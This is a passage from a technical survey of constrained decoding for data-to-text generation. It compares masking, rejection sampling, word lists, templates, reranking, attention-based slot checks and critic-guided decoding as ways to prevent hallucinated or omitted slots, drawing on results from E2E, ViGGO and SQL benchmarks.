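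The simplest way to get the right probabilities is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid drafts. In the Cotto example, 9.9% of drafts are valid, so it takes about ten drafts to get one valid sentence. With stricter rules it can take thousands.

Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, starts with masking and uses each output to improve its estimates of *h*. Its first sentence about Cotto would probably begin "Cotto has". While writing that sentence, ASAp records that the mask blocked 99% of the probability after "Cotto has", and lowers its estimate of *h* for that opening from 1 to 0.01. On the next attempt it picks "Cotto has" with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. After it has also tried "Cotto is", the probability of "Cotto has" settles at 9%.

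ASAp's first output is no better than masking's, which matters for a restaurant generator that writes one sentence per MR. Learning can also be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral 7B for each of 36 problems. On one programming problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct answers and masking gave 12. On another, ASAp gave 69 and masking gave 363, and ASAp was still far from the right probabilities after 2,000 samples. They found that ASAp had no strong effect on how many problems the model could solve. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the slowness to the fact that ASAp must encounter each kind of error before it can avoid it, and long outputs can go wrong in a huge number of ways.

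Later methods are more practical. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) returned to rejection sampling but made it learn faster. After each draft, its program, CARS, records every invalid token the model could have written at any point in the draft and never allows those continuations again. Unlike ASAp, CARS gives exact probabilities from the first accepted output.

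Spider is a benchmark of questions that a model must turn into SQL, the standard language for database queries. On it, Llama 3.1 8B answered 52.5% of questions correctly with masking and 57.8% with CARS, which averaged 1.11 drafts per question. Ordinary rejection sampling did about as well (57.6%) but averaged 2.06 drafts. The method from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), which approaches the right probabilities over repeated steps, reached 56.9% with ten steps. CARS works poorly when the model gives valid outputs almost no probability, or when errors appear late and have little text in common. On one task that required SQL test files, it could not produce 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts.

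These results favour a simple method, rejection sampling, for generating text from an MR. Large current models rarely add unsupported information, so if a rule rejected 5% of their drafts, the method would need only about 1.05 drafts per sentence. It would also work with a hosted model, provided a program can check the rule on finished text.

When that takes too many drafts, a program can estimate *h* in advance. Özgü and colleagues generated 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and trained a small model, SHIM, to predict from the parser's state and the next token whether the output would end up valid. SHIM reduced the divergence from the correct probabilities to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. However, SHIM must be retrained for each grammar, so it suits a fixed format better than a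 grammar that changes with every MR.

One can also make valid tokens more probable before masking. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) lets the model write an unconstrained draft, then applies the constraint while the model rewrites it. With the draft in its context, the model already gives most of its probability to allowed tokens, so the mask changes little. In data-to-text generation, though, an invented price in the draft could make the same price more likely in the final version. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards good complete outputs, which requires access to the model's weights.

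### A word bank for answering questions

*STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2024) restricts answers to words from the evidence. It handles questions that need several facts, such as which film an award-winning actor made with Chris Tucker. The model breaks the question into smaller ones, answers each from the supplied passages, and estimates how promising each line of reasoning is. To restrict the answers, the system builds a word bank from the question and the passages and removes common words such as "the".

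With the open Llama models, the program masked every word outside the bank. It could not do this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it put the bank in the prompt with an instruction to use only those words. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on 200 HotpotQA questions.

| Model | How the bank was applied | Without bank | With bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction | 40.5 | 45.5 |
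| GPT-4 | Instruction | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Mask | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Mask | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mask | 32.0 | 33.0 |

Bi and colleagues offer weak evidence for their claim that the word bank reduces hallucination. The largest gain came from GPT-3.5, which had no mask. The largest gain with a real mask was 2.5 points, or five questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. Exact-match scoring also rewards short answers in the right wording, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer invented facts.

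The instruction also seems not to have fully worked. One of GPT-4's published answers is "1969 to 1974", although "to" is the kind of common word that the program removed from the bank. A strict mask would have blocked this answer, but it would also have blocked the reference, "1969 until 1974", if "until" was on the list of common words. Masking can therefore cause errors when the word bank lacks words that a correct answer needs.

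### Templates for database queries

Jivani and colleagues more directly compared instructing a model with constraining its output. Their system, TeCoD, is for organisations whose staff often ask a database similar questions. It makes templates from past questions and their correct SQL by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. A template might count the schools in [string] that serve more than [number] free meals. For a new question, one model looks for a matching template, and a second writes the query, constrained to fill in only the blanks.

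The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result on questions adapted from BIRD, a difficult SQL benchmark. Every question had a matching template, but the system still had to find it. In the first results column, the prompt included three similar questions with their SQL. In the second, the prompt also instructed the model to follow the chosen template, and in the third, the decoder enforced the template.

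| Model | Examples only | Template by instruction | Template enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 50.7 | 54.6 | 86.9 |
| CodeS-15B | 64.3 | 69.4 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| XiYanSQL QwenCoder 7B | 77.8 | 82.0 | 89.5 |
| XiYanSQL QwenCoder 14B | 79.9 | 90.4 | 88.1 |

Instructions alone did not reliably make the weaker models follow the template. Enforcement brought all five models to nearly the same level, which suggests that they had differed mainly in how well they structured the query, not in the values they supplied. The 14B model did slightly better with the instruction than with enforcement. Jivani and colleagues suggest that a capable model can ignore a template that doesn't fit the question, whereas under enforcement a wrong template always produces a wrong query. Scores fell by 3 to 7 points on questions with no matching template, because the system sometimes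 imposed one anyway.

A correct template prevents the model from adding conditions that the template lacks, just as a list of allowed slots keeps other slots out of a sentence. The model can still fill a gap with the wrong value, and this caused most of the remaining errors. In one case, the query should have specified account 3 with a total of 3539, but the model wrote 3539 in both gaps.

Another error came from a loophole in the grammar. In SQL, two apostrophes in a row stand for one apostrophe inside quoted text. One model doubled the apostrophe that should have ended a card set's name, so the grammar treated everything after it as part of the name. This allowed the model to write the rest of the query, and then a second query, inside the name.

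### Whether format rules make the content less accurate

Preventing one kind of error could make a model worse in other ways. Lee and colleagues tested this on mathematics, science and logic problems by asking for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without a mask. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the requested format recovered most of the loss.

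Format requirements did little harm to the performance of newer closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with a required format than without one. GPT-5.4 nano also improved when it was only asked to use a format, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the interface enforced XML. Its accuracy rose by two points with enforced JSON, so the problem was specific to certain formats.

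*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing an output format could reduce accuracy more than requesting it. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by −5.7 to +3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The drop on Llama is a good reason to test a model before enforcing a format on it.

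Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Constrained Decoding*. They argue that earlier studies often compared different prompts or formats, and that masking matched or improved accuracy on eleven open models when both were kept the same. Gains reached 17.4% when the rule also excluded impossible answers, for example by fixing their type or length. JSONSchemaBench had earlier reported gains of up to 4%.

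They also offer a short proof. If the mask removes a share $m_t$ of the probability at step *t*, the probability of a correct answer *y*\* becomes

$$\tilde p(y^*)=\frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t(1-m_t)}$$

Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens. That total is never greater than 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely. This holds only if the rule allows that answer and the model's reasoning before it is the same with and without masking. A schema that forces the reasoning into JSON fields breaks the second condition.

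Scoring probably explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it from the required format. When Lee and colleagues' program couldn't read the format, it searched the text for the answer, so an unconstrained output with a missing bracket could still count as correct. Masking can improve scores less under that method. Which method is fairer depends on whether the system that receives the text could handle the missing bracket.

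The proof is also consistent with the distortion Park and colleagues found. Suppose, in the Cotto example, that every valid sentence starting "Cotto is" is faithful and every valid sentence starting "Cotto has" contains some other invented detail.

| Method | Faithful | Unfaithful but obeys the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free decoding | 9% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| Masking | 10% | 90% | 0% |
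| Correct conditioning | 91% | 9% | 0% |

Masking raises the share of faithful sentences from 9% to 10%, but it also turns nearly all the outputs that a simple check would have rejected into ones that pass. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the equivalent failure in small models "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as more worrying than invalid JSON. These numbers are extreme, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows mathematically that the distortion is small when the model already gives most of its probability to valid tokens.

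When a task needs reasoning, the usual remedy is to constrain only the answer. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches the constraint on. Putting an MR into words takes little reasoning, so a format rule probably does less harm there than on mathematics problems.

The Structured Output Benchmark comes closest to measuring slot errors, as it checks whether each value in a model's JSON output is correct. All 21 models tested produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In the audio test, where models got at most 27% of the values right, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

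## What the restrictions guarantee

A constrained decoder controls which tokens appear in a text, not what the text means, so its output can follow a schema perfectly and still contain most of the wrong values that unconstrained decoding would produce. Concluding that a text has no hallucinated slots requires a further assumption about what the allowed tokens can express, and that assumption is often false.

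### The guarantee and its assumption

Let $W(x)$ be the set of tokens that the decoder may write for the MR *x*. If the program masks every other token at every step, the finished text $y_1,\ldots,y_n$ satisfies

$$y_t\in W(x)\quad\text{for every } t$$

Every generated token belongs to the allowed set, whatever the network has learned, because a masked token has probability zero. If the allowed set changes from step to step, as it does when the program removes used placeholders, each token belongs to the set for the step at which it is generated.

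*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version for rules about whole strings. It calls constrained decoding sound if every string it returns obeys the rule, and complete if it can return every string that obeys the rule. Checking the finished string correctly is enough for soundness. The decoder also has to predict whether an unfinished string can still become valid. In one example, a model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the decoder has to block a plus sign because 2 is even, but it can allow another digit because "1+221" is valid. A wrong prediction can waste time or block a valid string, but the final check still rejects invalid ones.

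Soundness covers only the strings the decoder returns. Sometimes it returns nothing, as Balakrishnan and colleagues' generator did for about 1.5% of weather inputs. A system that then falls back on unconstrained output loses the guarantee in those cases. Completeness is harder to achieve. Nagy and colleagues prove that, under two common sampling methods, a decoder that never blocks a usable partial string never makes a valid output less likely. The result doesn't extend to greedy decoding or beam search, where rejecting one partial string can lead the search to a different valid output from the one it would have found without constraints.

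None of this involves slots. To rule out hallucinated slots, one has to add what we can call the wording assumption:

> No text made only of tokens in $W(x)$ states an attribute that *x* lacks.

Every token of the output is in $W(x)$, the set of allowed tokens. Under the wording assumption, no text made only of allowed tokens states an attribute missing from the MR, so the output cannot state one.

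A programmer can test the guarantee by comparing each token with the list, but the assumption is harder to check because it covers every text that the list permits. With 250 allowed words, there are about $10^{24}$ sequences of ten words. Most are gibberish, but the assumption fails if even one of the others states a missing attribute. Checking the list word by word isn't enough, because words that are harmless on their own can state an attribute together.

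### Wrong sentences made of allowed words

This MR has six of the eight E2E slots, and lacks the venue type and the area:

> name[Blue Spice], food[Italian], priceRange[moderate], customerRating[high], familyFriendly[yes], near[Rainbow Vegetarian Café]

Suppose the decoder may use the words in these slots and values, plus a shared list of words such as "a", "the", "is", "has", "serves", "and", "not" and "only". It can then write all of the following.

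| Output | Error |
|---|---|
| Blue Spice is a vegetarian café. | Adds a venue type and a kind of cooking |
| Blue Spice is not family-friendly. | Negation reverses a value |
| Blue Spice has a high price range and a moderate customer rating. | Two slots exchange values |
| Rainbow Vegetarian Café serves Italian food near Blue Spice. | The two places exchange roles |
| Blue Spice serves Italian food. | Omits four slots |

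Only the first sentence breaks the wording assumption. "Vegetarian" and "café" are on the list only because they are part of a landmark's name, but the decoder can use them to describe Blue Spice. Making the list case-sensitive doesn't help much, since "Blue Spice is a Vegetarian Café" would still be possible. A better remedy is to replace the landmark's name with a placeholder or make the decoder copy it whole, so that the separate words never become available. Smaller units make the problem worse. Goyal and colleagues' unweighted automaton, for example, could build unsupported words out of single letters.

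Function words can add claims too. In "Blue Spice serves the only Italian food near Rainbow Vegetarian Café", the word "only" implies that no other restaurant nearby serves Italian food. One could drop "only" from the list, but "not" is harder to remove because describing an MR with familyFriendly[no] may require it. The program could allow "not" just for those MRs, but the decoder could then put it in front of "Italian".

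The other four sentences are wrong but add no slot to Blue Spice, so they are compatible with the wording assumption. Ji and colleagues give the example of a basketball report that puts a team's record at 18–4 when the data lists five losses. A word list would probably not catch this error, since a 4 is likely to appear elsewhere in a table of basketball statistics.

The fourth sentence is wrong because, in exchanging the names, it also says the café serves Italian food. The exchange would otherwise be harmless, since each place is near the other. The fifth sentence is possible because a list of allowed words doesn't require the decoder to use any of them.

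A sentence can also follow the MR exactly and still be false. If Blue Spice switched to Thai food last month and nobody updated the record, "Blue Spice serves Italian food" is faithful to the input but misleads the customer. The restriction even prevents the model from correcting the error, because "Thai" is not on the list. To catch the error, someone has to compare the record with another source.

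### Right values in the wrong place

Exchanged values are a real problem in trained generators, and the restaurant dataset from *To Plan or not to Plan* (Nayak, Hakkani-Tür et al., 2017) makes this error easy. Each MR has a name, a neighbourhood, a cuisine and three of four qualities: decor, food quality, service and value for money. All four qualities share the same four possible values, from "mediocre" to "excellent". If a restaurant has decent decor and excellent food, the generator can write "excellent decor and decent food" without using a word that the MR doesn't support.

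Their generator was a sequence-to-sequence network with attention and no restriction on its output. They gave it the meaning representation (MR) in three formats, and one of the researchers checked 50 outputs for each format. Scalar precision measures how often the qualities had their correct values. The last column shows crowd workers' judgments of whether each slot appeared with the right value.

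| Input format | Extra slots found | Scalar precision | Slots correct, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot and value as separate tokens | None | 0.60 | 92.2% |
| One token for each slot–value pair | None | 0.86 | 86.3% |
| Slot vector joined to value vector | None | 0.98 | 95.3% |

None of the three formats added any slots, but this result is weaker than it seems. Each MR already contained six of the seven possible slots, and finding no added slots in 50 outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The differences in scalar precision are too large to ignore, and a word list would not have reduced them. The best format nearly eliminated the exchanges without any restriction, by tying each value to its slot in the input.

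The crowd workers' figures are also hard to reconcile with the researcher's. Half the slots in each MR are qualities. If 40% of those had the wrong value, at most 80% of all slots could have been right, yet the workers accepted 92%. The two checks covered different samples, but the workers probably overlooked many exchanged values, which are easy to miss in a quick reading because all the expected words are there.

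Copying longer stretches of the input reduces such errors, because the system cannot introduce an error inside a stretch it copies whole. It can still combine the stretches incorrectly. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) studied 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems that only select sentences or parts of sentences from the article. One summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" next to "to clean up the trash", although the article said they had died trying to climb Mount Everest.

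Annotators found some problem in 30.3% of the summaries, but this figure includes broader problems such as unclear pronouns and misleading selection. Only 3.9% had a pronoun or similar phrase that referred to the wrong thing, and 1.1% had a false connection like the one about the climbers. These are the two categories in which the summary says something the article doesn't support. The system that took the first three sentences had the fewest problems, which makes sense because it keeps the original connections between them.

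Language models with enforced formats make similar errors, and not only exchanges. *The Structured Output Benchmark* describes a model that lists someone's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supports only "country music artist". The field is legitimate and the value has the correct type, but "American" is an unsupported addition. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports on 100 model-written drafts that all fitted their schemas by construction. Annotators edited 77 of them, changing 272 of the 858 values, removing 44 and adding 23, so the drafts contained wrong values, additions and omissions.

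A schema can require a field to be present, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will put anything useful in it. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* describes a task in which a model had to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, requested only the search, with or without constrained decoding, because the schema required at least one action, not both. Llama 3.2 1B, under one of the two constraint tools, requested both actions and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

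The first failure is easy to fix by requiring both actions. The second resembles the lone full stop that Shen and colleagues' generator wrote for the familyFriendly slot. A rule against empty text would not have stopped either output.

### Whether restricting words guarantees more than restricting brackets

Elder and colleagues argue that their restriction gives a stronger guarantee than Balakrishnan and colleagues' brackets. They say the bracket method guarantees that every opening bracket gets a closing one, but not what the brackets contain. Their own method puts the wording of each slot into the input, so a decoder can guarantee that this wording appears in the output.

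Their description of the rival method is too harsh, since the brackets must also match the slots in the input tree. But they are right about the contents of the brackets. Balakrishnan and colleagues themselves found wrong words inside correct brackets, as well as forbidden slots with no bracket.

For additions, the wording assumption supports Elder and colleagues. The bracket method leaves every ordinary word available, so the assumption is false from the start, and the method works only to the extent that the network marks its phrases consistently. A word list removes "cheap" and "riverside" entirely. Some additions, such as the vegetarian café, still get past the list, but they would get past the brackets too.

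A word list alone is weaker against omissions than the bracket method, which at least requires a labelled phrase for each slot. With only a word list, the decoder can stop after "Blue Spice serves Italian food". Elder and colleagues' full proposal addresses this by requiring the output to express all the listed wordings and no others.

That requirement prevents more errors when the wordings are longer. If the input lists only "high" for the customer rating, the decoder can attach "high" to the price. If it lists "high customer rating" and the decoder has to copy the phrase unbroken, the decoder can't move "high" to the price. But people often don't write this way. Nayak and colleagues' crowd workers grouped slots that shared a value, as in "decor and service are both decent", and a rule that required the phrases "decent decor" and "decent service" would forbid that sentence.

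Even when it keeps phrases unbroken, the decoder can still make errors, such as writing "not" before "family-friendly" or giving the high customer rating to Rainbow Vegetarian Café. One of Elder and colleagues' published outputs places Blue Spice near that café and then continues, "It is not family-friendly." Most readers will correctly take "it" to mean Blue Spice, but no rule about words or phrases ensures this reading.

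The claim is right about additions if the word list is chosen carefully, but it goes too far if it means that the text's content will match the input's. The experiment can't settle the question because Elder and colleagues tested only the rule about "restaurant", not the full restriction.

### Sentences written in advance

Templates restrict the output most, because a person writes the whole sentence and the program only fills in the values. For example, "{name} serves {food} food near {near}" has no place for a price range. The wording assumption is also much easier to check, because a reader only has to read the templates and can look for wrong relations and misplaced values at the same time.

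Templates can still contain mistakes. Elder and colleagues mention a system with automatically built templates that reached only about 92% accuracy on E2E, mostly because the templates left out attributes. The evidence on handwritten templates is mixed. In Elder and colleagues' test, a slot-matching script found no errors in 630 outputs from the best template system in the E2E challenge. Shen and colleagues had people read 120 texts from the same system, and the readers found ten missing facts but no wrong ones. These results conflict if the two studies counted omissions in the same way, but neither found any added information.

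Writing rules by hand takes time, but language models can now do much of the work. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had several language model agents write and test Python programs that turn facts into sentences. The agents worked from the facts alone, with no human-written texts. The finished programs average 168 lines and run without a language model, so all their output comes from rules that a person can read.

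Six experts checked 100 outputs from each of three systems on WebNLG. Major hallucinations are unsupported facts, and minor ones are slips such as misspelled names.

| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 40% | 22% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 5% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Program written with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2% |

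With 100 outputs, the program's true rate of major hallucinations could still be as high as 3%. The omissions show that rules can omit a slot just as a network can, but rules are easier to repair. Two software engineers found the line of code that produced a given word in about ten seconds on average. They fixed every output that had an omission, nearly always in under five minutes.

The program has no knowledge of its own, so it can't correct false inputs from memory and should treat them the same as true ones. Lango and Dušek tested this on facts from the GEM 2024 shared task, whose organisers had switched the names in some of them. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, found unsupported facts in 3.4% of the program's outputs for the true facts and 6.9% for the altered ones. Either the program's rules handled the switched names badly, or the judge counted some false statements as unsupported even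 though they were in the input. For the prompted Llama model, the rate rose from 2.7% on true facts to 20.9% on altered ones. Some of that rise may be real, but the program's results give reason to suspect that the judge's errors contributed to it.

### What each restriction excludes

The table applies the same test to five restrictions. The placeholder mask allows each placeholder once and prevents the sentence from ending until all have appeared. The word list is the one from the Blue Spice example. The automaton accepts any sequence of common words and whole values from the MR. The bracketed tree follows Balakrishnan and colleagues' rules. In the full template, a program fills the gaps from the MR.

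| Restriction | Addition | Omission | Repetition | Wrong value | Wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder mask | Excluded if ordinary words state no attributes | Excluded if every slot has a placeholder | Excluded if ordinary words state no attributes | Possible | Possible |
| Word list | Excluded if the wording assumption holds | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Automaton | Excluded if the wording assumption holds | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
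| Bracketed tree | Excluded if every attribute is in a matching bracket | Excluded if the words in each bracket express its slot | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Full template | Excluded if the template is correct | Excluded if the template is correct | Excluded if the template is correct | Excluded if the template is correct | Excluded if the template is correct |

All five restrictions work on strings, but the errors are in meaning, so no entry is simply "excluded". The placeholder mask guarantees that PRICE appears exactly once, but the network can still write "a PRICE customer rating". The automaton keeps names intact, which prevents "a vegetarian café" but not "Blue Spice is Rainbow Vegetarian Café". If extended to record which values it has already used, it could also prevent the decoder from leaving out a value or copying it twice. With six slots, it would have only 64 combinations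 to track.

Text generated with brackets can still repeat a fact, because a single bracket can state it twice. Shen and colleagues' generator has a similar rule against reusing a slot, but within one segment it wrote that Amsterdam-Centrum is part of Amsterdam and then repeated the statement after "and".

Wrong relations get past the brackets even when every label is correct:

```
[INFORM [NEAR Rainbow Vegetarian Café ] serves [FOOD Italian food ] near [NAME Blue Spice ] ]
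```

The slots in a clause may come in any order, so the program accepts this sentence.

The full template keeps its advantage only if a program fills the gaps, because a language model can put a value in the wrong gap, as happened with Jivani and colleagues' database queries.

The conditions in the table also differ in how well a developer can check them. A developer can read the templates, or confirm that every slot has a placeholder, before the system generates any text. The wording assumption can be checked only partly. A developer can confirm that each known way of stating a missing attribute needs a forbidden word, but the E2E training texts contain an average of 133 wordings per slot value, so this check is bound to miss some. The conditions for the bracketed tree concern what the network does with words it is free to use, so a developer can check them only by examining the network's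 outputs.

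## Catching the errors that restrictions allow

A decoder restricted to the words in Blue Spice's MR can still call the restaurant a vegetarian café or describe it as not family-friendly. To catch such errors, a program must identify what a sentence states and compare that with the MR. It can check finished sentences, each word as the decoder generates it, or the training texts.

### Choosing among finished candidates

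Reranking selects among the generator's outputs without changing the generator. Beam search produces several candidates, a separate check identifies the slots in each one, and the program picks the candidate with the fewest mismatches against the meaning representation (MR). The check can be a slot aligner, which matches patterns, or a classifier trained on pairs of MRs and texts.

This only works if a good candidate is there to pick. Suppose the MR describes Cotto as a coffee shop near The Bakers, and beam search returns three sentences:

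| Candidate | Probability | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cotto is a cheap coffee shop near The Bakers. | 0.14 | Adds a price range |
| Cotto is a cheap coffee shop. | 0.10 | Adds a price range, omits the landmark |
| Cotto is a coffee shop. | 0.08 | Omits the landmark |

The first and last candidates have one error each. If the program breaks ties by probability, it outputs the one with the invented price range. The faithful sentence, "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers", was less probable and dropped out of the beam. If additions count double, the program picks "Cotto is a coffee shop", which is incomplete but doesn't mislead anyone.

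A wider beam doesn't always help. Kedzie and McKeown (2019), in *A Good Sample is Hard to Find*, gave an E2E generator a short MR with Burger King as the landmark, a value that appears in the training data only in MRs with eight attributes. Even with 512 candidates, none mentioned Burger King.

Masking and reranking offset some of each other's weaknesses. If a mask blocks "cheap" during the search, the two sentences with a price range never enter the beam, and the faithful one is more likely to stay there. The reranker can then check for negated or swapped values, which the mask lets through.

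### Slot control in the E2E Challenge

Only some of the sequence-to-sequence systems in the E2E Challenge used reranking. The table groups the systems by how they controlled slots and gives the results of Dušek and colleagues' pattern-matching script. It includes the challenge's baseline, TGen, and one set of handwritten templates, TUDA.

| Slot control | Systems | Fully correct outputs | Outputs with an addition |
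|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking with a classifier | TGen, Gong, TNT1, TNT2, NLE | 63–92% | 2–13% |
| Reranking with a slot aligner | Slug, Slug-alt | 91%, 78% | 5%, 13% |
| Reranking by total attention to each slot | Harv | 54% | 16% |
| Modified attention, no reranking | Zhang, Chen | 27%, 11% | 0%, 1% |
| None | Adapt, TR1, Sheff2 | 5–50% | 0–13% |
| Handwritten templates | TUDA | 100% | 0% |

All eight systems with reranking had more fully correct outputs than any of the five without it. But the difference is almost entirely in omissions. Zhang's system and TR1 added nothing, but 73% and 52% of their outputs, respectively, left something out. A generator that writes short texts has fewer chances to invent an attribute, so the results give no evidence that reranking reduces hallucinated slots.

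The systems also differ in many other ways, so the closest thing to a controlled comparison is between ZHAW1 and ZHAW2. Both are generators outside the sequence-to-sequence group, and both track which slots they have used. ZHAW1 also had a classifier, which it used in training and for reranking, but 70% of its outputs were fully correct, compared with 76% for ZHAW2.

Crowd workers who checked the outputs agreed that the systems without reranking left out the most. Their judgements of additions are harder to trust, because they reported added information in 19% of the outputs from TUDA's templates, more than for any other system, although the script found none. Judging the wording alone would not have exposed the omissions. Judges who did not see the MR ranked Sheff2 first for naturalness, although only 5% of its outputs were fully correct.

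### Using attention to find missing slots

A slot aligner needs patterns for every slot, and someone has to write new ones for each domain. Juraska and Walker replaced the patterns with the generator's own attention weights. Their method, SEA-GUIDE, works with encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART, whose decoders have several layers that attend to the input. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. In models fine-tuned on the video game dataset ViGGO, they found three useful patterns:

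- **Verbatim mention:** Just after the decoder copies a word from the input, its lowest layer attends almost entirely to that word. When the text so far was "What is it about third", the weight was on "third" in the slot value "third person".
- **Paraphrased mention:** Just before the decoder paraphrases a value, the higher layers attend to that value. "Poor" received a high weight before the decoder wrote "distasteful".
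- **Unrealised mention:** When the decoder is about to end the text, attention to a slot suggests that the text has left it out. In one example, "Xbox" received attention at two points where the sentence could have mentioned it, and again at the end.

The program takes the highest weight among the heads and compares it with a threshold:

| Pattern | Layers | Threshold | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
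| Verbatim | First only | 0.9 | Records a definite mention |
| Paraphrased | Average of the lower half | 0.4 for T5-small, 0.3 for BART-base | Records a tentative mention |
| Unrealised | Average of all layers | 0.1 | Deletes a tentative mention |

The program uses only the lower half of the layers for paraphrases because the top layers often spread their attention over several slots that could come next. It keeps a separate record for each of the ten candidates in the beam. When the search ends, it picks the candidate with the fewest missing slots and breaks ties by length-adjusted probability.

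In tuning, SEA-GUIDE lowered BART-base's slot error rate (SER) on ViGGO from 2.04% to 1.09%. The verbatim pattern alone lowered it to 0.91%, but BLEU also fell, presumably because the program then favoured candidates that copied values word for word. Adding the paraphrase pattern restored BLEU but raised the SER to 1.39%, and adding the unrealised pattern then lowered it to 1.09%.

The table gives the SER on the three test sets. The last column is for reranking with the handwritten slot aligner.

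| Dataset and model | Greedy | Beam search | SEA-GUIDE | Slot aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO, T5-small | 1.65% | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| ViGGO, BART-base | 2.70% | 2.02% | about 1.1% | 0.39% |
| ViGGO, T5-base | 0.61% | 0.66% | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| ViGGO, BART-large | 5.50% | 1.78% | 1.41% | 0.27% |
| E2E, T5-small | 1.60% | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| E2E, BART-base | 1.97% | 3.39% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
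| E2E, T5-base | 1.85% | 3.94% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| MultiWOZ, T5-small | 1.15% | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |
| MultiWOZ, BART-base | 1.18% | 1.12% | 0.63% | 0.40% |

The slot aligner has an unfair advantage here, because the same aligner calculated the SER. SEA-GUIDE does not use the aligner, so its near-zero results on E2E are more convincing. These results also mean that the ten candidates nearly always included a complete one, even though plain beam search often chose a different candidate.

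None of these figures include additions. Juraska and Walker place arbitrary hallucinations outside the method's scope because there is no reason to expect a recognisable pattern of attention to the input when the decoder writes something unrelated to it. SEA-GUIDE also has trouble with yes/no slots, where the decoder gives little attention to the value. It accepted a sentence in which a game was not available on Linux, although the game was available according to the MR.

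The unrealised pattern suggests that information about an omitted slot is still available when the text ends, but that the end marker is more probable than a continuation that mentions the slot. A better choice of candidate can therefore fix many omissions without retraining. The pattern doesn't explain why the text ended, though. In Moradi and colleagues' tests, changing a translation model's attention rarely stopped the model from ending its text, so attention can help detect an omission without being its cause.

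### Judging each word during decoding

A check that runs during decoding can steer the generator before the faithful sentence drops out of the beam. Lango and Dušek (2023) did this in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*. Their critic is a classifier that reads the input and the text so far and estimates the probability that the two match. The decoder multiplies each word's probability by the critic's estimate for the text including that word:

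$$\tilde p(y_t=w)\;\propto\;p(y_t=w\mid y_{<t},x)\;c(y_{<t}w,\,x)^{\lambda}$$

Here *c* is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much influence it has. In the earlier example of a weak input signal, the generator had written "Cotto is a" and was about to add "cheap". With made-up estimates from the critic and λ = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Next word | Generator's probability | Critic's estimate | New probability |
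|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| coffee | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| pub | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Lango and Dušek train the critic on the generator's training data, with the original texts as good examples and artificially corrupted ones as bad examples. The generator needs no retraining. They report improvements over ordinary decoding on WebNLG and on OpenDialKG, a dataset of fact-based conversations.

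Unlike a mask, a critic needs no list of forbidden words, so it could also lower the probability of "easy on the wallet". But it doesn't rule anything out, and it can be wrong. If unsupported prices are common in the training texts, the critic may learn to accept them, since its training treats those texts as correct. It also has to score unfinished sentences, where a missing slot may still appear later. A decoder can use both methods, with the mask removing words that are certainly wrong and the critic reweighting the rest.

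### Training on checked text

The same kinds of check can improve the training data, so that fewer drafts need correcting. Correcting the inputs in the E2E data had already removed most of TGen's errors. Kedzie and McKeown instead used a generator to produce more training data for its successor:

1. Train a generator on the original data.
2. Make up an MR, favouring rare values, and generate 200 sentences for it.
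3. Keep the 20 most probable sentences and use a parser to find the slots that each one states. Discard any sentence without a valid reading.
4. Pair each remaining sentence with the slots the parser found, even if they differ from the made-up MR.
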